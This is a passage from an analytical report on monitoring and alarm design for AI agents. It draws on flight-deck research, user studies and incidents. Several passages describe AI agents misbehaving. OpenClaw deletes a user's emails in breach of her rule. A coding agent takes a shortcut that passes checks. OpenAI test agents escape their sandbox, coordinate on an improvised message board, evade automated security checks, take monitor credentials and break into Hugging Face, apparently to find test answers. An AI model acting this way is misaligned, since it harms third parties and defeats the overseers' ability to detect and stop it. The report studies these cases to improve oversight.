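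Her log displayed each command, but a log of actions cannot show that an instruction has been lost. Passi and Singh report that agent interfaces now commonly include a pane showing the current contents of the context, such as recent messages, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. With such a pane, she might still have missed the loss, because it would appear only as one missing line in a long list that keeps changing.

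Compaction probably caused the deletions. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a later exchange in which Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question restated the rule. Passi and Singh also warn that the reasons a model gives for its actions are often inaccurate or incomplete.

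Another possible cause is a conflicting instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files before the incident, but had not worked out whether she had missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the account to Yue and does not present it as established.

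Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the arrangement had worked on the test inbox for weeks. But that inbox was too small to fill the context, so this failure could not occur there however long she used it.

### Overseers rarely watch the work in progress

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them daily. The developers put effort into setting limits, writing instructions and working out plans with the agent before a run, and into reviewing its code afterwards. They seldom watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did look mostly skimmed.

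During a run, they noticed indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long or a conversation going through too many turns. One developer had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things nobody had requested, and attributed this to an overfull context. Estimating the state of the context from elapsed time may be good enough for deciding when to start afresh, but it cannot show when an instruction drops out.

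The researchers suspect that developers watched so little because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. If so, the habit was reasonable when the interviews took place in July and August 2025, but agents can now work alone for much longer. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, so their habits may not be typical.

During review, many developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A plan shows what the agent was going to do, so it can mislead in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. Developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code for a large shared system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

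Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group, the users of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see.

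None of these figures measures how much users miss. An approval rate of 93% could mean that people click without reading or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Interruptions show that users sometimes noticed something, but there is no count of the turns in which they should have interrupted and did not. The shift towards automatic approval matters for silent changes because a request for approval is one of the few signals that make an overseer look at the screen.

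### Errors in full view

Agents usually record what they do in great detail, which is part of what makes them hard to oversee. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

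In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. This is the same kind of change as the Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning, because the agent replaced a missing measurement with an estimate and continued.

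The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

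The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so differences in task difficulty may partly explain the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the steps.

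For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new display. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant part of the record. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones.

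Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the true increase could be close to zero, but the ticks could plausibly have caused one. The researchers prepared them from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a green tick. A summary of an agent's state is unreliable when the data behind it is wrong, as with the alarms on the Royal Majesty.

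Checking only the result does not solve this either. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close enough to the average for the answer to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

For another task, the lead researcher relied on a plot of a fly's left and right leg tips. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, so a glance shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks plausible. A good visual cue makes checking fast enough to do often, but it covers only the failures that somebody thought of.

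### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on missed errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a defect that the check did not catch. Participants had been told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

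In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome. The researchers could show where the other 43 went wrong because they had traced what participants did in each case.

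| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. By contrast, most of the Boeing 747-400 pilots who stayed in the wrong navigation mode had looked straight at its name. Overseers of coding agents seem to have more trouble at the earlier stage of getting the evidence, because there is no fixed place to look and they have to work out what to test.

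In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their final code 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. An overseer's assurance that everything looks fine is therefore poor evidence that it is. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish tasks where they recognised the defect from those where they didn't, which supports Mumaw and Billman's warning against judging monitoring by gaze alone.

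Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came in the next task, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

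The overall rate of 28 in 71 is specific to these defects, because success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. At least one participant also admitted to making less effort because the stakes were low. More importantly for monitoring displays, the participants were looking for mistakes in finished code, not for a change in the agent's state.

### A proposed standard for reporting an agent's state

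Agents have no agreed way to report their state. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) is a first draft of a protocol for this. Each agent sends short messages to a status server, which forwards them to dashboards. To protect confidential material, the messages carry the agent's state but never its instructions or output. The draft divides the state into five parts.

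| Part of the state | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and has work | Idle, busy, paused, unreachable |
| Health | Whether it can work properly | Healthy, degraded, rate-limited, stalled |
| Task | The progress of each task | Working, awaiting approval, delegated, failed |
| Floor | Whose turn it is in a conversation between agents | Requesting the floor, has the floor |
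| Governance | Restrictions on the agent | Normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy violation |

Under the draft, each agent must send a heartbeat, a signal that it is still running, at a set interval. The server therefore does not rely on a failed agent to report its own failure. If no heartbeat arrives for two and a half times the set interval, or 25 seconds for an agent that reports every 10 seconds, the server marks the agent as unreachable.

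An agent can keep sending heartbeats while its work is stuck, so it may also send a counter that goes up whenever it completes a step. If the counter stops for too long during a task, the server marks the agent as stalled. Supervising software and human operators can also report on an agent, and the agent cannot lift a quarantine it did not impose.

The sample dashboard lists 12 agents by how much attention they need. An unreachable agent comes first, with its last known task marked as stale, and a quarantined agent comes second. The latest events appear beside the list, newest first. Marking old information as stale is an improvement on the Royal Majesty's console.

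However, the order depends on the states that the protocol can express, and those only partly match the inventory.

| Change in the inventory | Nearest state in the draft | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The provider substitutes or updates the model | Degraded, which can cover a fallback to a smaller model | A change that the agent does not know about |
| Instructions drop out of the context | None | The whole change |
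| Permissions or network access widen | None; "sandboxed" means that permissions have narrowed | The whole change |
| Sub-agents start | Delegated, plus a registration for each agent that reports itself | Sub-agents that nobody registers |
| An isolated test reaches real systems | Policy violation | Everything until some component detects it |

Such a dashboard would have shown OpenClaw as busy, healthy and working while it was clearing Yue's inbox, and so would have listed it near the bottom. The draft allows developers to add their own states, so a developer could define one for a condensed context. Gosmar and colleagues present the protocol as a proposal for discussion. Their dashboard uses invented data, and they report no trial with people using it.

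### How far the flight deck findings apply to agents

Overseers of AI agents face all the conditions that make pilots miss mode changes. Harmful changes are rare, the automation usually works, and the overseer has other things to do, as in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. If the short-lived effect of a visible failure in the coding study is real, it suggests that overseers of agents also relax once the automation works again.

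One overseer may watch dozens of agents, while two pilots share one autopilot. Suppose an overseer looks at one agent a minute, chosen at random, and has ten minutes to act after an agent silently changes. With two agents, the chance of looking at the changed agent in time is more than 99%. With 12 agents it falls to 58%, and with 50 to 18%. Sorting the list of agents helps only if the change affects the agent's position in it.

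Agents also have no fixed list of modes. An airliner has about 25, each with rules that a pilot can in principle learn. An agent's next action depends on its instructions, everything in its context, its tools and the exact version of the model, and the agent may act differently when given the same task twice. An overseer who correctly reads the agent's state may still be unable to predict its next step. Training therefore can't help overseers as much as it can help pilots, and limits on what the agent can do matter more.

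Overseers also lack physical cues. Pilots in the icing experiment felt the control column move, and drivers sensed the car drifting. An agent that has lost an instruction, however, keeps producing text at the same pace and in the same tone.

The one advantage of an agent's text log over the pilot's green box is that it lasts, so software can search it later for a change that no person noticed. This helps when harm takes hours to develop, but not when an agent empties an inbox in minutes.

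Because of these differences, the miss rate of 30% to 40% from airliner studies should not be applied to agents, and there is no equivalent figure for them. The studies of overseers described here measured whether people found errors in finished work, or asked people how they supervise. None of them changed an agent's model, permissions or context during a task, displayed the change and recorded who noticed. A designer who needs a detection rate for a particular dashboard will have to measure it.

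## Setting alarms on a dashboard for AI oversight

When an AI agent loses an instruction or gains access to a new system, its dashboard can interrupt a person, add a line to a list for someone to read later, or stop the agent. Flight deck designers rarely have the option of stopping, because an aircraft has to keep flying. Most agents can wait an hour with little harm, so the reasoning behind flight deck alarms doesn't fully apply to them.

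### Whether to interrupt a person

Overseers of coding agents seldom watch the work in progress, so a change that only appears on a display may go unnoticed until the task is over. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written by people from companies, universities and civil society groups, proposes automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a person. Its main reason is that agents act directly, so by the time someone reviews a finished task, the agent may already have moved money or deleted records.

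Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give an example from March 2026, when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. They add that tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. (Srikumar leads AI safety at Partnership on AI and also worked on its report, so the two works are not independent.)

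Much of the case against alarms comes from the same article. Analysts who monitor company networks for intruders face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent report burnout. Alarms about agents could be harder to judge. If an agent that checks new bank customers triggers an alarm, the reviewer may have to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice with alarms. The earlier base-rate calculation's estimate of five minutes per alarm would then be too low.

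Agents can also act too fast for people to keep up. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems with several agents. They also worry about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Summer Yue was in that position when she watched OpenClaw empty her inbox, and an alarm would have added little to what she already knew.

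A middle position is to have software judge every action and pass only some to a person. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) proposes that software permit, deny or send for human review each consequential action, and that the decision be recorded. His example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless alone, but in sequence they could be a theft. Sirkkavaara develops such a tool, so he has a stake in the proposal.

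Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that supervisors can become desensitised and that runtime controls can be overloaded. He thinks the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions together. Sirkkavaara answered that banks already score every transaction and send only a small fraction to a person. This approach can limit the load, but the bank still has to choose the fraction. Wehrung's question is also easier to address, since an agent without permission to delete data needs no alarm for deleting it.

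### Whether to stop the agent first

An automatic stop does not depend on anyone noticing anything. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what a needless stop costs. Let p be the chance that the signal is true, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Stopping pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop costs $20 in delay and staff time, and missing a real problem costs $2,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than 1% of the signals are true. That rate would be far too low for an alarm that interrupts a nurse, but it may be acceptable for one that pauses the drafting of a report. If the agent runs a live service, a needless stop might cost $5,000 and a justified one might prevent $20,000 of harm, so at least 20% of the signals would have to be true.

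The formula leaves out what happens after the stop. Someone has to look at the agent and restart it, and a person who restarts agents all day may do it by habit. Stopping can also cause damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some customers in the old one and some in the new one, so the designer has to define a safe place to stop, such as the point before the next change to a live record.

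Some critics of monitoring would go further and limit what agents can do, by confining them to an isolated environment (a sandbox) or withholding capabilities. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring exists for the rest. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports their first point, because the agents escaped the sandbox OpenAI had confined them to. But monitoring also failed to prevent the breach.

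An alarm can often be combined with a stop, which gives a person time to respond. Without a stop, Yue had only minutes. If the software had paused OpenClaw before its first mass deletion and then called her, she could have answered the next morning. An alarm alone is enough only when harm takes longer than reaching someone, letting them decide and carrying out the decision. If a company allows 30 minutes to send the notification and another 30 to assess it, any change that can do harm within an hour needs an automatic stop or a limit on the agent.

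### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its employees' coding agents with another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor examined both the agents' tool use and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It looked for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or the company's rules and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the remainder in custom or local setups, and that more severe cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

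According to Tarre, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms in roughly five months and none at the highest level. Many of them came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. The moderate alarms averaged about seven a day. If each took five minutes to review, one person would need about 35 minutes a day, so this monitor does not seem to have overwhelmed its reviewers.

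The low load is good news only if the monitor missed little, which is hard to judge from the figures. Tarre reports that it caught everything that employees had reported themselves, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor caught all ten, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 reports, all caught, the limit would be about 3%.

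Even then, the comparison would cover only behaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice. An agent that hid a step well enough to fool its user may also have fooled the monitor, and neither count would include that case. The absence of alarms at the highest level also doesn't prove that nothing that severe happened, because the monitor may have missed a serious case or graded it as moderate. Planting known cases would give a better estimate.

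If a company uses its latest model to monitor other copies of itself, a model inclined to deceive its overseers might not report a copy doing the same. OpenAI staff have said that they run several monitors over each session, including older models, and that the problem they mostly saw was agents too determined to finish the task. This makes deliberate cover-ups less likely, but the models could still share errors.

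Two limits mattered more that summer. First, the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, so its alarms could start an investigation but not interrupt an action. Second, the 99.9% referred to coding traffic. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, such as training and testing new models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a research workload.

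### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Some of them left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to the test. OpenAI says people at the company had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

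| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Observed it; similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity | Responders and on-call staff | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
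| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of a shared software service | Incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | The public | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began to stop the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

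The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach of 11 to 13 July. The responders correctly connected the activity to the test and found that agents were using the message board to move around the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. The alarm may have looked normal to them because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious network activity, much as HOLD mode looks normal on an ordinary descent.

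The alarm on 5 July sounded because heavy agent activity had brought down a service that other work depended on. Like the altitude chime on Flight 401, it responded to a consequence, and it came nine days after agents had taken control of the service. This time responders discovered the takeover and took substantial action. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not learn of the message board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

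On 19 July the alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alarm is less dependable if the agents it watches can get its credentials, so the monitor and the means of stopping an agent should both be out of the agent's reach.

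Axios concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates what OpenAI wrote, which was that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response might not have prevented the breach if it had been only another round of repairs. The responders on 5 July closed the routes they had found, and the agents soon found another. Stopping the test on 27 June and keeping it stopped would very probably have prevented this breach.

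### Alarms that nobody raised and alarms that nobody acted on

OpenAI mentions no alarm in its account of the period from 8 July, when the agents were back on the internet, to 19 July. The breach began and ended in that period, and Hugging Face announced it before any of OpenAI's own systems flagged it. This was an unraised alarm. On 27 June an alarm did sound, and the right people received it and understood much of what it meant. Staff investigated it, but the test went on, so for the purpose of preventing harm the alarm went unanswered. The sighting in May is harder to classify because people at OpenAI knew about it, but nobody turned their observation into a signal that required a decision.

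If no alarm sounds, the designer must extend the monitoring or improve the trigger. If an alarm sounds but nobody acts on it, better detection hardly helps. The chance of stopping an agent in time is the chance that an alarm sounds multiplied by the chance that someone then stops the agent in time. If these are 90% and 30%, the result is 27%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 30%, whereas raising the chance that someone acts in time to 90% would give 81%. Extra alarms could even make timely action less likely by adding to the operator's load.

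OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training, evaluations and internal coding with its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something of concern. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

The most important change is probably that OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it, because the alarm was true and they could not have shown otherwise. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it is setting out who has the authority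 to pause or restart work.

The timeline of 19 July shows roughly what the rule could achieve. If someone had received a page at 12:03 and paused the test half an hour later, it would have stopped at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. If the notification had taken another 30 minutes to arrive, the test would have stopped at 13:03. This assumes that responders could identify the right workload and halt it immediately. OpenAI was still developing the tools to do that when it published the report.

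OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It judged this already knowing what to look for, so the monitors may do less well on behaviour that nobody has described yet. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, independently examined the agents' behaviour. According to The Next Web, they found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. This fits what happened in May, when an internal team saw the message board a month before any alarm sounded. The finding suggests that oversight should rely on people as well as software, so an employee who sees something odd should be able to trigger the same response as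 a monitor.

Checking actions before they happen would avoid some of these delays. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission and, if one is risky, either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary results, OpenAI reports that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested from the incident. The agents in the July test ran without this review. A test of full hacking ability has to leave out some safeguards, but the company could still have checked whether each action stayed inside the test.

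### Matching the monitoring to the stakes

Nobody can afford to watch every agent equally closely. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank, and that the records are often spread across several companies that do not share them. Using AI to check the work also costs money. One set of filters Anthropic built to detect policy violations added 23% to the computing cost of running its model. Anthropic later cut the added cost to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

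The saving comes with weaker detection, because cases the light check passes never reach the better one. If each check catches 90% of the dangerous cases it examines, the pair catches only 81%.

Partnership on AI proposes three tests of how much monitoring an agent needs.

| Factor | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling personal or financial data; altering critical code; affecting someone's health | Scheduling; summarising; writing a biography |
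| Reversibility | Making payments; deleting data; sending messages | Working in a sandbox or test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing and combining its own tools; remembering across sessions | Following a fixed workflow with set tools |

This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget. Partnership on AI also wants layered checks before an action, during it and across several steps. OpenClaw would have rated high on all three factors, because it had access to Yue's personal email, could delete it and chose its own commands. An agent that only summarises meeting notes would need little more than a log.

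The weak point is that an agent's rating can change while it works. The table treats a sandboxed agent's actions as reversible, which is right only while the agent stays in the sandbox. The agents in the July test belonged in that cell until they got out, and then almost nothing they did was reversible. A company that sets the level of monitoring only at deployment will be watching such an agent least closely when its rating stops being true. Even agents in the lowest tier therefore need monitoring for changes that could alter their rating, such as leaving a sandbox or gaining access to personal data.

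For the same reason, companies should be wary of sampling, which Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, citing the practice in network security of recording perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for activity that goes on for a long time, because a sample will eventually include some of it. But a change of permissions may happen only once, and a company that records one event in a thousand will almost certainly miss it. Such changes are also rare and their records take up very little space, so there is no need to sample them.

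Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. It separates the AI system's task from the oversight of that task, and divides the oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or halt individual outputs. People in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. In the third layer, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. An overseer who cannot deal with a risk can pass it to another layer.

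Monitoring can be treated as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. For this to work, the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be able to act, and a suitable action must exist. These five conditions correspond closely to the four stages of looking, noticing, understanding and acting, but they separate the overseer's authority to act from the tools available.

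The framework locates OpenAI's failures fairly precisely. Before July, information about research agents was less available than information about coding agents. On 27 June a tool detected the activity, and responders interpreted most of it correctly but underestimated the danger. The leaders who might have taken it more seriously never got a full account, which was a failure to pass information between layers. On 19 July the responders could act, though it took them hours.

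Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for recording who monitors what, how often, what rules they use to decide and what action they may take. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers only used the template to describe these systems and did not measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors. The template also does not determine which changes need an alarm, but asking its question about decision rules before 27 June would have been useful.

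### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, the system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

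- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

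Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it leaves the method open and does not mention alarms. The US rule for airliners, by contrast, specifies levels of alarm and how many senses each must reach. A provider might comply with a clear display if there is evidence that overseers notice changes on it in time. Otherwise, it is hard to see how oversight could be effective without an alarm, an automatic stop or a redesign. This argument rests on the wording, which a court could read differently. The duties also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for dispute.

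Sirkkavaara reads more into the article, arguing that effective oversight of an agent requires a decision on every consequential action, though he accepts that the Act prescribes no technical design. The text supports his point that a log nobody reads is not oversight, but it has no rule about individual actions except for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

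The item on automation bias may be the weakest. It calls for overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness is a poor substitute for a signal that reaches someone who is busy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects on legal grounds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A company that buys a well-designed system can still assign one employee to watch 200 agents.

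These duties are not yet in force. According to the European Commission, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU postponed both sets of rules with a package of amendments.

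It is unclear whether a general-purpose agent will count as high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that under draft guidelines, a system could be classified as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. That could include many ordinary agents. A provider could not avoid this classification by pointing out that a human oversees the system.

The Act would probably have done little about the July breach. The Next Web notes that the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. Article 14 covers systems used by customers or by the provider itself, and probably does not cover a hacking test in a laboratory.

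### An example with 200 agents

Suppose a software company runs 200 agents that write code, test it and update customer records. Together they complete about 2,000 tasks a day. Forty employees assign the tasks and are responsible for the results, and a security engineer and a platform engineer are on call at all times. The table sorts ten state changes by the alarm criteria set out earlier. The rates are invented, and a real company would have to replace them with its own.

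| Change of state | Times a day | Treatment | Reason | Recipient | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents start, within the agreed limit | 6,000 | Log | Nobody needs to act | Nobody | 0 |
| The agent's context is condensed and every restriction survives | 996 | Log | The agent's limits are unchanged | Nobody | 0 |
| The provider updates the model | Fewer than 1 | Change list, one entry for all agents | Behaviour may shift, so standard tests need rerunning | Platform engineer | 0 |
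| An agent falls back to a smaller model | 20 | Change list | The work may be worse, but the owner reviews it before use | Task owner | 0 |
| An overseer clicks "always allow" | 40 | Change list; the permission ends with the task | The overseer knows now but may forget | The same overseer | 0 |
| A colleague requests access to customer data for an agent | 3 | Alarm; access waits for approval | Usually legitimate, but the data's owner may not know | Data owner | 3 |
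| An agent stops responding partway through a change to live records | 2 | Alarm | The agent has already stopped, and someone must finish or reverse the change | Task owner | 2 |
| A restriction disappears when the context is condensed | 4 | Automatic stop | Harm could follow in seconds | Task owner | 4 |
| A test agent contacts a system outside the test | 1 | Automatic stop of the whole test | Other agents may be doing the same | Security engineer | 1 |
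| The monitor stops receiving an agent's records | 2 | Automatic stop | Nobody can see what the agent does next | Platform engineer | 2 |

Each automatic stop also raises an alarm, because someone has to decide what happens next. That makes 12 alarms a day. Six go to task owners, so each of the 40 owners gets one about every seven days. The data owner gets three, the platform engineers share two, and the security engineers get one. If the company raised an alarm for each of the roughly 7,070 daily changes, and each alarm took five minutes, handling them would take about 590 hours a day.

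Stopping a test agent can be justified even though the cause will usually turn out to be a wrong setting. If a needless stop costs $500 in lost computing and staff time, and an attack on another company's systems would cost $1 million, then by the formula above, stopping pays when more than about one signal in 2,000 is true. The security engineer should also have to give a reason for restarting the test beyond "it is a hacking test."

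At night and on weekends, an alarm about a stopped agent can wait until the agent's owner is back. An alarm about a half-finished change to customer records should go to the platform engineer if the owner does not answer within 15 minutes.

The total of 12 also assumes that the changes happen independently. If the monitoring service fails, the records of all 200 agents disappear at once, and the rule in the last row would stop them all and raise 200 alarms. The dashboard should combine these into one alarm, "monitor has lost contact with 200 agents". The company may also decide beforehand to let agents without access to live systems finish their tasks.

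The total depends most on how good the check for lost restrictions is. For this check, the company has to store each restriction outside the conversation and compare the stored copy with the summary whenever the software condenses the context. A summary may keep a restriction in different words, and a crude comparison would report it as lost. If that happened on 5% of the 996 harmless occasions, there would be about 50 false alarms a day on top of the original 12. Task owners would each get more than one a day, nearly all false, and would probably begin restarting their agents without looking. It would be better to have the software copy the stored restrictions back into the context each time it condenses it. The agent might still disobey them, but it would no longer lose them without anyone knowing, and the company could move the row for lost restrictions from automatic stop to log.

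## Testing the alarms and keeping them working

An alarm system can itself fail silently. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled, and nothing on the control room's screens showed it. About two hours later, a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power.

### FirstEnergy's missing alarms

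The operators relied on sounds, on-screen messages and an automatic log to learn when a power line disconnected ("tripped") or a voltage went out of range. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators could have followed events by checking its displays one by one. But they had no reason to check, because they would also have received no alarms if the grid had been healthy.

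| Time | What happened | What the control room knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Sees no sign of it |
| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, trips and reconnects | Gets no alarm; AEP calls at 14:32, but the operators do not pursue it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Screens slow down; automatic pages go to the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
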